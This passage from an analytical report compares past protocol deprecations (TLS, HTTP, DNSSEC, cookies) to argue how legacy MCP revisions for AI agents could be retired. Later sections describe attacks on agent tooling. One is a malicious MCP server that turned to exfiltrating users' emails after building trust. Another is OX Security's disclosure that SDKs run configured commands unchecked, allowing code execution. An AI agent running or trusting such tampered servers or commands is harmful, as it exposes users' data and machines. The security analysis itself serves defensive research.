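The growth largely stopped around 2020, when every browser still accepted plain HTTP. An attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. If someone in a café follows an old http:// link, the site would normally redirect the browser to its HTTPS address, but an attacker on the café's Wi-Fi can answer first and send the browser to their own page. The label appears only after the connection has exposed the user, and an ordinary redirect is too quick for it to appear.

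Thompson and colleagues found that by far the largest group of remaining HTTP visits went to private sites, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Issuers can't give that address a certificate because thousands of networks use it for different devices. Excluding private sites raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. If nearly all private visits use HTTP, private sites make up about 60% of unencrypted page loads on Windows and more than 80% on Linux.

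A browser security rule also kept some public pages on HTTP. Browsers stop an encrypted page from loading unencrypted content, so a router maker whose set-up page has to talk to the router over HTTP had to leave that page unencrypted too. Google has since added a permission that lets an encrypted page reach devices on the local network if the user agrees. Other companies used HTTP only to redirect visitors to HTTPS. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits and found that many of them had never given the switch any attention, though it wasn't especially hard.

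### Chrome starts asking first

In October 2025 Google gave a year's notice that Chrome would ask for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. The prompt had been an optional setting since 2022. Google had tested it as a default on a small percentage of users, and in 2026 extended it to the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's stricter protection mode. On 21 October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026) announced that Google had turned the prompt on for all users, on schedule.

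Chrome asks permission once for each insecure site, and again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Private addresses are exempt. In Google's early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, the same prompt would have appeared so often that people would have learned to click through without reading it.

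HTTP still works, so its deprecation isn't complete. Users can continue to a site with one click, and Oberoi (2026) points out in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* that they can also turn the prompt off in the settings. But by default, Chrome no longer makes an unencrypted connection to a public site until the user has approved that site. The approval covers only that site, whereas the Firefox button brought back TLS 1.0 and 1.1 for every site at once.

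Google says no other browser does this by default for everyone. Google was probably able to go first because users can get past the warning in a second, which gives them little reason to change browsers over it.

### What a DNSSEC signature proves

To look up a name, a computer asks a resolver, a server that finds the address. Internet providers usually run one for their customers, and Google and Cloudflare offer public ones. An attacker who gets a forged answer into a resolver can send the resolver's users to a machine the attacker chooses. DNSSEC adds signatures that let the resolver check that an answer came from whoever controls the domain and that nobody changed it on the way. The signatures don't hide the lookup or show whether the domain's owner is honest.

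For example.org to have this protection, several parties have to act:

1. The owner, or the company that runs the domain's DNS, signs its records with a secret key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The owner passes a fingerprint of that key to the registry for .org, which publishes the fingerprint under its own signature.
3. The managers of the root, the top level of DNS, do the same for .org.
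4. The resolver, which keeps a copy of the root's public key, checks every signature from the root down to the answer. If one is wrong, it returns an error and no address.

Step 2 is easy to miss. Pakistan's registry recently signed .pk, and a scan on 11 October 2026 examined 158,561 names under it. CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that one name passed the full check. Another 1,230 had signatures but no record at the registry, so resolvers could not trace their keys back to the root.

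The registry's record also protects against fallback. If an attacker strips the signatures from an answer, the resolver rejects it, because a signed record from .org has already shown that example.org has a key. An MCP client has no such record to check. Even in DNSSEC, the protection covers only domains that have opted in. If the registry's signed records show no key for a domain, the resolver accepts unsigned answers.

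### Why nobody refuses unsigned answers

Bucknall and colleagues put DNSSEC adoption in the single digits, twenty-one years after its introduction. Even at 9% adoption, a resolver that refused unsigned answers would cut its users off from 91% of domain names. This figure counts names rather than lookups, so the true loss could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the popular names are signed. Users would quickly switch to another resolver. Even an MCP client that refused legacy servers would lose a smaller share of its servers.

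The owner of a single domain has little reason to sign, either. Signatures help only visitors whose resolvers check them, around a third of internet users by recent estimates. For a website, HTTPS already blocks much of the harm from a forged address, since the attacker's machine normally can't present a valid certificate. Signing also adds the risk that the owner will let a signature expire or change keys in the wrong order, which stops the domain from resolving for everyone whose resolver checks signatures.

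Large, expert operators make such mistakes too. On the night of 5 May 2026, something went wrong with the signatures of .de, Germany's national domain, after a new signing key appeared. Measurements collected in *de DNSSEC issues ?* (Davids, 2026) show that the operators went back to the old key before the domain recovered.

Resolver operators have a similar problem. If an operator checks signatures and a popular domain has made a mistake in its signing, the operator's customers can't reach the domain, but customers of providers that don't check can. The customers who lose access then blame their own provider.

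Supporters of DNSSEC think its reputation has done more damage than its actual failures. Barbara Jantzen of deSEC, a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, argues in CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026) that two old sources still shape opinion, a list of outages since 2009 and a critical blog post from 2015. Jantzen has a point, because a list of outages doesn't show how common failures are without the number of domains that worked. But a better reputation would not change the incentives, since a domain owner who knows that failures are rare still gains little from signing until more resolvers check signatures.

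### Replacing the root key

DNSSEC does have one hard deadline, for replacing the root key. Every resolver that checks signatures depends on this key, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has to replace it from time to time. SIDN, the Dutch registry, warns in *New KSK-2024 trust anchor published on IANA website* that a resolver without the new key will block all queries for signed names after the change.

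Resolvers can learn a new key automatically. ICANN publishes the new key next to the old one and signs both with the old key. After seeing the new key there for 30 days, a resolver begins to trust it. Later ICANN starts signing with the new key, and some months after that it revokes the old one.

ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017. CircleID (2017) explained that the automatic method had never run in production. For years, nobody outside could tell which keys resolvers held, so engineers had designed a way for resolvers to report their trusted keys. In these reports, some resolvers appeared to trust only the old key, but it was unclear how many of them served real users. ICANN postponed the change and attributed the delay to "confusing signals" (ICANN, 2018). Investigating the problem and contacting operators took a year.

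The change on 11 October 2018 went smoothly. APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) reports that ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports that nothing had come near the threshold its community had set for reversing the change. That doesn't settle whether the extra year was necessary, since operators also had that year to update. CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019) describes an odd side effect at Verisign, which operates some of the root servers. Requests for the root's keys climbed to 75 times their earlier level, about 7% of Verisign's root traffic, and subsided only when the old key left the root in March 2019.

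A root key is supposed to last about five years, but the first two each lasted eight. Roy Arends of ICANN listed the reasons in slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. The pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff handle the key, and ICANN then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware that held it was nearing the end of its life. The replacement entered the root on 11 January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted it, according to ICANN.

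This time ICANN kept its date, 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, but reported that one administrator's mail had stopped going through on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system.

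The day after the change, Reddit's main page loaded on Jukka Niiranen's home network, but its images didn't. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced the fault to the router, which checked signatures but had only the old root key, even though ASUS had released its latest software on 31 August, nearly twenty months after the new key entered the root. Volunteers who maintain an alternative version of the software had added the key in February. ICANN's 95% figure covers only resolvers that report their keys, so it could easily have missed home routers like this one.

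The lookups worked again after Niiranen set the router to skip the signature check for those lookups. Other owners of the router will probably find the same fix and leave the check off. A change of root key can break only the resolvers that check signatures, so only the operators who adopted DNSSEC bear the risk.

ICANN's next change will replace the signature algorithm as well as the key. ICANN (2026) describes the current algorithm, RSA, as still secure but prefers the newer ECDSA, which more signed domains already use and all major resolver software supports. Domain Brief expects a new key in 2027 and RSA's removal from the root in 2029.

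## What separated completed deprecations from stalled ones

DNSSEC has no deadline because nobody can enforce one. Browser makers, Microsoft and Google could enforce their deadlines, yet they finished only some of the deprecations they announced. The table compares ten cases with legacy MCP, the revisions that open with a handshake. "Use lost" means what stopped working along with the old version, or what would stop working today if somebody refused the old version. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

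| Case | Result | Use lost | Who could refuse, and at what cost to themselves | Replacement ready | Date moved | Staged warnings | Exceptions | Outside penalty for keeping it | Who could block the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in browsers | Completed | 0.3% of Chrome page loads | Browser makers; little, as they moved together | Yes | Once | Yes | Companies, until May 2021 | Card industry rules | Nobody |
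| SHA-1 certificates | Completed | No comparable figure | Browser makers; little | Yes | No | Yes | A few payment processors, until early 2017 | None | Nobody |
| Long-lived certificates | On schedule | None, as old ones expire | Any large browser maker; very little | Mostly | No | Yes | Certificates already issued, until they expire | None | Issuers, until Apple bypassed them |
| Passwords for reading mail, Exchange Online | Completed | Under 1% of the original tenants turned it back on | Microsoft; a lot | Mostly | Twice, plus an extension | Yes | On request, until the end of 2022 | None | Nobody |
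| Passwords for sending mail, Exchange Online | Stalled | Not switched off | Microsoft; a lot | Not for many scanners | Twice | Yes | Any tenant, with no end date | None | Nobody |
| Old Android targets on Google Play | Completed for new apps and updates | None on phones | Google; little | Yes | No | Yes | Installed apps, with no end date | None | Nobody |
| Manifest V2 extensions | Completed | No comparable figure | Google; little | Yes, but weaker for ad blockers | Once | Yes | Companies, until Chrome 139 | None | Nobody |
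| Third-party cookies | Abandoned | About 30% of publishers' income per advert, in a test | Google; part of its advertising business | No | Three times, then dropped | Trial on 1% of users | – | None | UK competition regulator |
| Plain HTTP | Under way | Little, as users can click through | Browser makers; little | Yes | No | Yes | Private addresses | Card rules, US federal order | Nobody |
| Unsigned DNS | Stalled | Over 90% of domain names | Resolver operators; most of their service | Yes, but hard to run | No date | No | – | None | Domain owners, by not signing |
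| Legacy MCP | No switch-off planned | 73% of visible endpoints | Makers of popular clients; a lot | Yes, since July 2026 | No date | Only for single features | – | None | Client makers, by keeping the fallback |

MCP has no date for retiring old revisions because its deprecation policy covers only individual features. Whole revisions fall under MCP's versioning rules, which, according to Model Context Protocol, label a past revision "Final", meaning complete and closed to changes. Those rules never make a Final revision invalid. Large vendors are adding support for the new revision, but that doesn't mean they will refuse older ones. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), for example, announced on release day that support was coming across the Claude products.

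### How much a good plan helps

The Internet Architecture Board sets the long-term technical direction of the IETF. It published its advice on moving from one protocol to another as RFC 8170. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, its editor, recommends that a plan include:

- an understanding of what people already use, including non-standard variants;
- the incentives of everyone who has to act;
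- phases, with a criterion for starting each one;
- a way to measure success;
- a contingency plan;
- a way to tell people about the plan and take in their feedback.

Google's plan to phase out third-party cookies was at least as thorough as the plan to retire old TLS versions, but only the TLS plan worked. Google published phases, consulted for years and measured the effect on 1% of its users under a regulator's supervision. The two cases differed in their incentives. Website operators could usually fix their TLS with a software update, whereas publishers stood to lose a lot of income without cookies. Thaler warns that an analysis of incentives can be "led astray by wishful thinking", and Google's belief in 2020 that its tools would satisfy advertisers within two years looks like an example.

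Thaler also asks whether removal will happen on a fixed date or once use falls below a set level. Google's condition for removing cookies was instead that its tools meet the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, any of whom could say that the tools didn't. For plain HTTP, Google waited until its warnings would be rare, which it could measure itself. A usage level is harder to dispute, although people who dislike the change can keep use above it by not upgrading.

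While the old and new versions coexist, the old one can keep spreading, which makes it harder to remove. This happened with SHA-1, where certificates valid past Microsoft's deadline became more common after Microsoft announced it. It is probably happening with MCP too, since many legacy-only endpoints in the autumn sample seem to be new listings.

Thaler considers timelines "impossible to impose on uncoordinated transitions at the scale of the Internet". The completed cases in the table are consistent with this, because each had a gatekeeper who could coordinate the change. The ARPANET, the US defence research network from which the internet grew, also had operators who could do this. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, they permanently disabled its original protocol on 1 January 1983, so every machine had to use TCP/IP, whose specification was sixteen months old. The network had few enough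 machines for everyone to change on the same day, and anyone who refused had no rival network to join.

Where rivals exist, Thaler suggests that an independent body get them to act at the same time, so that none loses customers to the others. The Internet Society did this for World IPv6 Launch, when companies jointly switched on the newer system of internet addresses. The browser makers coordinated among themselves on TLS. Microsoft and Google didn't need to coordinate with rivals for Exchange Online and Manifest V2, so coordination seems to matter only when users can easily switch to a competitor that still accepts the old version.

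### Who pays and who gains

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), an earlier document from the same board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight cases to learn why some protocols spread and others don't. They found that, at the start, it mattered most that the people who bear the cost of a protocol gain from it and that early adopters gain even if nobody else follows.

Security mattered much less. WEP, the first encryption for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious flaws because it was better than nothing and each network could turn it on independently. Attackers often target a protocol only after it has become popular. MCP has also become popular while its access rules are still optional. Developers download its SDKs more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic.

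DNSSEC fails on both factors, since the domain's owner bears the burden of signing and mostly other people benefit. Better tools haven't helped much. One recent standard, authenticated bootstrapping, automates the step that owners most easily miss, getting the first key to the registry securely. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer et al., 2025) found that 99.9% of the zones (sets of domain records) at the companies that offered it followed the standard correctly, but only three companies offered it.

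Thaler and Aboba's factors in RFC 5218 explain the completed deprecations much less well. Extension developers had to rewrite their code for Manifest V3, Android developers have to retest their apps every year, and Exchange Online customers had to reconfigure or replace working programs. In the first two cases, much of the benefit went to other people, and even in the third, many customers saw only the extra work. They complied because Google or Microsoft would otherwise have cut them off. RFC 5218 is therefore a good guide to which upgrades will spread without force, and a switch-off is a way to get the others adopted.

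Making a new protocol version easy to adopt can make the old one harder to remove. Thaler and Aboba favour updates that stay compatible with older software, since people can then upgrade one at a time. MCP's July revision allows this, because a server can support both old and new clients. But such a server loses nothing by keeping the old revision, and none of the endpoints that added the new revision in the autumn dropped the old one.

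Thaler and Aboba also advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. DNSSEC is well past that. The replacement for legacy MCP is only four months old, so it is too early to call legacy MCP's retirement stalled, even though most of the visible servers haven't switched.

### A worked example of the adoption threshold

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model why a security measure can fail to gain its first adopters. Each user compares the cost of adopting it with a benefit that grows as others adopt. If the cost exceeds the benefit for the first few users, nobody starts, even when everyone would be better off if everyone adopted.

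Suppose 100 operators run MCP servers, and each could add a check that proves who is calling. The check costs an operator 30, in whatever unit one likes. Each other operator who already has it adds 0.5 to its value, perhaps because more clients then support it. If *n* others have the check, adding it pays when

0.5 × *n* > 30, so when *n* > 60.

The first 61 operators to add the check would get no net benefit, so none of them adds it. If all 100 had it, each would get a benefit of 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 at a cost of 30.

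Now suppose the maker of a popular client announces that it will refuse servers without the check, and that this would cost each of them 20 in lost users. Adding the check now pays when

0.5 × *n* + 20 > 30, so when *n* > 20.

The refusal cuts the threshold from 60 to 20. If a second client of the same size also refuses, an operator without the check stands to lose 40, which is more than the check costs. Even the first operator to add the check then gains, so there is no longer a threshold.

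Ozment and Schechter call the avoided loss a "compliance benefit". The benefit doesn't have to apply to every operator. In the example without any refusal, a large buyer could make 61 operators add the check and leave the other 39 to follow, because adding it would then be worth more than 30 to each of them. Ozment and Schechter also suggest subsidies, bundling the measure with something people want, and persuading groups to adopt together. Their curves flatten out as more people join, and real operators have different costs, so real thresholds are less exact than 60 or 20.

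The client maker has a threshold too. Ozment and Schechter describe a similar choice for a recipient deciding whether to reject messages that carry no proof of origin. Suppose the client maker gains 15 in avoided attacks by refusing unchecked servers and loses 1 for each server it can no longer reach. Refusing is worthwhile only when fewer than 15 servers lack the check, so the client maker waits until 86 operators have it, while the operators wait for the client maker.

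A deadline can break this deadlock if people believe it. If both client makers name a date and the operators believe them, all 100 add the check beforehand and neither client loses a server. If the operators doubt the date and wait, each client maker has to choose on the day between losing 100 servers and postponing. Each will probably postpone, and the operators will doubt the next date even more. This example extends the original model, which assumes that late adopters face no penalty. It fits the history of third-party cookies well, since advertising companies saved money by ignoring Google's first date.

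Card companies required online shops to use HTTPS, but the mandate was too small to get other sites to adopt it. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 site certificates, against 40 million names in .com alone. Most of the web switched only after free certificates had cut the cost and browser makers had reserved new features for encrypted pages. These changes match the suggested subsidies and bundling.

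Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would spread and then help other secure protocols, because a domain could use it to announce which ones it supported. Twenty years later, DNSSEC adoption is still in single-digit percentages. Their model explains the slow uptake quite well. It can also explain why servers add a new version of a protocol, but not why any of them would give up the old one unless a gatekeeper refuses to accept it.

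### Do deadlines only follow a decline?

Companies may announce a deadline only when hardly anyone still uses the old version, so the schedule gets credit for a decline that was already happening. Chrome's procedures make this plausible. When Thompson asked for approval to remove the old TLS versions, a reviewer, Mounir Lamouri, pointed out that such requests usually include the share of page loads affected. The first person to approve the removal gave "dropping usage" as a reason. A process like this selects features that are already fading, so its successes are weak evidence of what a deadline can do to a popular one.

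The TLS figures support the sceptic. TLS 1.0 carried nearly all the encrypted connections that Kotzias and colleagues recorded in 2012, and its main successor barely appeared until late 2013. If TLS 1.0 was still close to 100% at that point, it took about 4.2 years to fall to the 2.8% they recorded in February 2018. The share left after each year was then about

0.028^(1/4.2) ≈ 0.43,

a fall of 57% a year. In the year after the browser makers' announcement, the share of Chrome page loads on the old versions went from 0.68% to 0.3%, and 0.3 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.44, a fall of 56%. The announcement left no visible mark on the trend.

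This comparison is rough, because the two measurements cover different software and the starting point is a guess. The last users of an old version are usually the slowest to leave, so a steady pace near the end could itself be an effect of the announcement. The 0.3% figure also makes this group look smaller than it was. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* found that more than 850,000 websites, including major bank and government sites, still depended on the old versions in the month when browsers were due to block them, despite more than a year's notice.

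Three cases in the table began while use was still large:

- **Manifest V2.** Google announced its successor in October 2018, before any extension could use it, so practically all of the more than 180,000 extensions in Chrome's store depended on the interfaces that Google meant to replace.
- **Google Play.** In the years before the yearly rule, 93% of current apps targeted an out-of-date Android version.
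- **Exchange Online.** About 70 million accounts signed in with a bare password when Microsoft's team started work.

Google and Microsoft completed all three deprecations, at least for the software their rules covered. Some of the decline would have come anyway as people replaced old phones and programs. But developers had no reason to drop Manifest V2 until Google made them, and many programs that could already sign in to Exchange Online the new way did so only after Microsoft changed a setting.

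Research on other software shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python applications, which found 49 still compatible with Python 2 about eight years after Python 3 came out. Python 2 kept working throughout that time. They also cite a 2026 study of programs that depend on a language model run by an AI company. When the company retires the model, requests to it fail, and most of the migrations the study observed came after the retirement date. Some people evidently act only after something breaks. If MCP server operators are similar, a client maker that sets a deadline should expect much of the upgrading to happen after it.

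The sceptic is therefore wrong about platforms that one company controls, but has a stronger case about shared protocols. In all three of those cases, a single company ran the store or service, and people who ignored its rules lost access. SHA-1 comes closest to an exception, because issuers were still selling SHA-1 certificates when Microsoft set the first dates, and competing browser makers completed the phase-out. But certificates have expiry dates, which MCP servers lack. Refusing legacy MCP today would require rival companies to refuse a shared protocol version while most of the other side still depended on it, and the table has no case of that.

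A late deadline can still be worth setting, as the POODLE attack on the little-used SSL 3.0 showed. Refusing such a version protects everyone an attacker could force back onto it, even if no operator upgrades as a result.

### Which factors hold up

Every completed case had a gatekeeper that could refuse the old version and did. The power to refuse seems necessary but isn't sufficient, since Google could have blocked third-party cookies at any time and Microsoft could still refuse passwords from scanners.

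The completed cases also had a replacement that worked for most of the people affected. Manifest V3 is the weakest example, because ad blockers could still run but lost some of their capabilities. In the two cases where the replacement failed a large group of users, the deprecation stalled. Google abandoned its move to advertising without cookies, and Microsoft keeps postponing a switch to modern sign-in that did not work for many users of old office scanners. A working replacement achieves little when nobody is in a position to require it, as with DNSSEC.

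Exceptions did less harm when they had an end date. Companies could keep TLS 1.0 in Chrome until May 2021, and payment processors could get SHA-1 certificates only until early 2017. Where an exception had no end date, the old behaviour survived, as with SMTP passwords and the payment terminals that the card industry exempted. Old Android apps still on people's phones are a similar case, because Google never extended its store rule to them.

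The other factors have clear counterexamples:

- **A date that moves.** Microsoft moved its Exchange Online deadline twice and Google moved the one for Manifest V2, and both finished. Google's repeated delays to cookie removal came from an obstacle that never went away, which the delays only gave it time to discover.
- **A cheap refusal.** Microsoft finished in Exchange Online even though the customers it cut off were paying it.
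- **Staged warnings.** Most cases had them, including passwords for sending mail, which stalled anyway, so they can't explain the difference.
- **Outside penalties.** Most completed cases had none, and the card industry postponed its own TLS deadline by two years.
- **Someone who can block the change.** The UK regulator's powers made cookie removal harder, but the certificate issuers who voted down a shorter lifetime in 2019 held it up for only a year.

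Eleven cases are too few to prove much about nine factors. The sample also favors deprecations that left plenty of documents, and those that companies quietly drop usually leave few. The cases aren't independent either, because Google was among the decision-makers in seven of the ten cases other than MCP, so some of the pattern may reflect how Google works rather than how deprecations work. Judging whether a replacement was "ready" is also easier in hindsight.

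A better test would start with a complete list of the features one company had announced it would remove, define each factor in advance, and count how many removals the company completed. Chrome's developers discuss such removals in public, including some they failed to complete.

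## Who could enforce a deadline for agent protocols

The makers of popular clients are the most likely enforcers of a deadline for agent protocols. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon welcomed MCP's July 2026 revision on the day it came out, in statements that Model Context Protocol published. None of the companies gave a date in those statements for dropping older revisions.

### Client makers already turn some servers away

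When Codex refused pgEdge's server and Visual Studio Code refused Asana's new one, the server operators took on fixing the problem, presumably because a server depends on a popular client more than the client depends on any one server. But neither refusal was a policy, and two cases are weak evidence.

Anthropic's directory of connectors is probably the best place to try a deadline. It lists more than 950 MCP servers, compared with more than 21,000 in the official registry in August, and millions of people use them every day. A rule for the directory would reach those users while affecting only about a thousand operators, few enough for Anthropic to test every server.

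Anthropic could copy Google Play's approach. From a set date, new and updated listings would have to support a recent revision and require a login for private data. A year or two later, Anthropic could hide older listings that still did not meet these requirements. Its July announcement contains no such rule.

A directory rule would not cover servers inside companies. Anthropic is testing tunnels that connect Claude to servers on a company's private network, where the company's own administrators control access. They can already authorize a connector once for all their staff through the company's login system. Microsoft's Foundry toolbox puts many MCP tools behind one address, with central control over identity and monitoring. An administrator could in principle refuse old protocol revisions at a shared address like this.

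### Listing checks go out of date

Unlike a certificate, which stays the same until it expires, a server can change the day after a directory approves it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for sending email through Postmark. Its maker published fifteen versions, which built trust, and then secretly made it copy users' emails to an outside server.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The most worrying group is the 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name, because installed clients get no notice. Kraishan thinks most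 of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

The percentages make the registry sound less stable than it is. Many of the silent changes were just rewritten descriptions, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and the figures leave out servers with only one version. As a share of the whole registry, the servers that changed anything come to

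4,547 ÷ 21,643 ≈ 21%.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and similarly found that about three quarters of the entries never changed, and 11.9% changed within any 30 days.

Bharti tested whether reviewers with little time could re-check only the servers that change most often. Re-checking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed, but only about 10% of all servers with changed descriptions, because many of the changes came from new servers. Bharti recommends re-checking an entry whenever its text changes, which software can detect automatically, and checking the whole registry from time to time. In the last month of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day, few enough for an automated checker to handle easily.

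Neither study could detect changes in the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 live servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools returned different results over time, although every server still reported the same version. At least one of them reports current conditions, so its results should change, but a client that relies on the version number would miss harmful changes too.

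A deadline for passing a check therefore does little unless the checks continue. Kraishan suggests that the registry store tool definitions, and that clients ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to another host. Client makers could add this consent request immediately, without anyone else's help.

Kraishan's scan also gives client makers a reason to refuse HTTP+SSE. It raised a high-severity warning for 44.2% of servers that declared the old transport, but for only 12.3% of those on its replacement. Many warnings were false alarms, and the old transport is probably a sign of neglected code rather than the cause of the flaws. Even so, refusing it would cut off a group of servers that triggered warnings far more often.

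### SDK defaults and hosting companies

SDK maintainers probably reach more developers than any directory does. They mark deprecated features and choose the default settings for servers built with their SDKs. Kraishan traced most of the serious findings to a few common settings, such as accepting connections from any network or switching authentication off. Safer defaults would prevent these problems in many new servers, even if their developers never read the specification.

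However, the SDK tier system may discourage maintainers from dropping old revisions. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that the Ruby SDK reached Tier 1 with full marks on two revisions of the specification. An SDK that dropped the older one would presumably lose marks.

Hosting companies could raise the floor for many servers at once. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 servers from two directories, the official registry and Smithery, a company that also hosts MCP servers. Of the 76 that responded, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Sohail measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1:

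(65/76)² + 3 × (3/76)² + 2 × (1/76)² ≈ 0.74.

Sohail counts anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. But 150 of the 179 servers came from Smithery, and all of Smithery's reachable servers share one web domain. If those 56 are all on Cloudflare, then 9 of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry are too. The index for those 20 alone would be

(9² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) ÷ 20² ≈ 0.28,

which is barely above the threshold. Sohail also dates the measurements to June 2025, when the official registry listed only 29 remote servers.

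Of Smithery's 56 reachable servers, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 others. Smithery puts a single sign-in service in front of every server it hosts, so developers get access control without writing it themselves. Careful developers may also be more likely to choose Smithery, which would explain part of the gap. A host could also enforce a minimum protocol revision at sign-in. However, logins keep out researchers too, and Sohail couldn't inspect the tools on 63 of the 76 servers.

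### What OpenAI did with the Assistants API

Like Microsoft with Exchange Online, OpenAI needed nobody's cooperation to retire its Assistants API, which let developers build agents whose instructions, tools and conversations OpenAI stored. OpenAI gave developers a year's notice in August 2025 and removed the API on 26 August 2026, the date listed in its *Deprecations*.

The shutdown of the Assistants API didn't raise any safety requirements. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* justifies the change with simplicity, better performance and new features, including web search, MCP and computer use. The replacement, the Responses API, therefore gives agents more ways to act. Every developer had to rewrite their integration anyway, so OpenAI could have used the migration to require, say, confirmation before risky tool calls, but the guide includes no such requirement.

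The guide told developers to turn each assistant into a reusable prompt stored on OpenAI's platform, but in June 2026 OpenAI deprecated those prompts too, with a shutdown due on 30 November. Anyone who followed that advice on the last day had to move again within 96 days.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a model, or three for specialized variants, though previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster over safety or compliance concerns. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

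Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code for changes that moved programs off retired models and interfaces, to see how developers respond to such dates. About 82% of the changes came after the shutdown. The share was only 13% for the Assistants API but 89% for Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice.

Kim takes this as evidence that longer notice helps, and it probably does, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only the Assistants API had a firm one-year notice. OpenAI gave about six months' notice for several other models, and the late share for those ranged from 59% to 97%. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, whereas changing models often means editing a name, and the extra work may encourage people to plan.

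The 13% is probably too low as well. Kim's search ended in September 2026, about a month after the shutdown, and across all the retirements only 27% of late changes arrived within the first month. If developers on the Assistants API follow the same pattern, the late changes will eventually amount to

0.13 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 0.48

for every 0.87 that came on time, so the late share would be

0.48 ÷ (0.87 + 0.48) ≈ 36%.

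That is still far below 89%.

Postponing a date seems to have weakened its effect. In March 2026 Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Developers kept migrating at 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush before either date. By contrast, after three Anthropic retirements on short, firm schedules, the weekly number of fixes jumped 25-fold.

Developers also didn't learn much from experience. Kim found 85 projects that went through two or more retirements. They were late for 73% of first retirements and 73% of later ones, although they fixed the problem sooner in the later ones. The sample is small, but it gives client makers little reason to expect that one deadline will teach operators to meet the next.

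### The dispute over local servers

Anthropic has turned down one proposal to raise MCP's minimum safety requirements in a single step. An MCP client starts a local server by passing a command from its configuration to the operating system. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that the official SDKs run this command without checking that it starts an MCP server, so anyone who can change the configuration can run their own programs on the client's machine.

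OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a harmless test package into nine of the eleven MCP directories they tried. OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs so that a client would start only servers described in a verified manifest (a file that identifies the program) or run only commands on an approved list. OX argued that one such change would immediately protect every product built on the SDKs.

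Anthropic declined and, according to OX Security, described the behaviour as "expected". Bucknall and colleagues explain that MCP's trust model assumes no attacker can write to the client's configuration, so application developers are responsible for keeping outsiders away from it. MCP's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". ARMO, another security vendor, defended the design by comparing it to Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, which has started programs from configuration files in the same way since about 2015 without this being called a critical flaw.

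Anthropic's argument works well when users write their own configuration, because they meant to run the command. It works less well when a product lets somebody else write it, for example through a web form. Strictly speaking, the mistake is then the product developers', but OX lists ten products with flaws of this kind, which suggests that the SDKs make the mistake easy to make.

OX underestimated how hard its proposal would be to adopt, though. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the change would have broken the way every existing local server starts. It would have worked only after server authors had published manifests and client makers had begun to check them.

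A dated deprecation could have been a compromise. The SDKs could add support for manifests, then warn developers who don't use them, and finally refuse other commands by default. Under MCP's policy, a deprecation in March 2027 would allow removal in September 2028.

Client makers wouldn't have to wait that long, because the client starts the program. OX names Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each make one of these, and any of them could require manifests in its own product.

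### Control by a few companies

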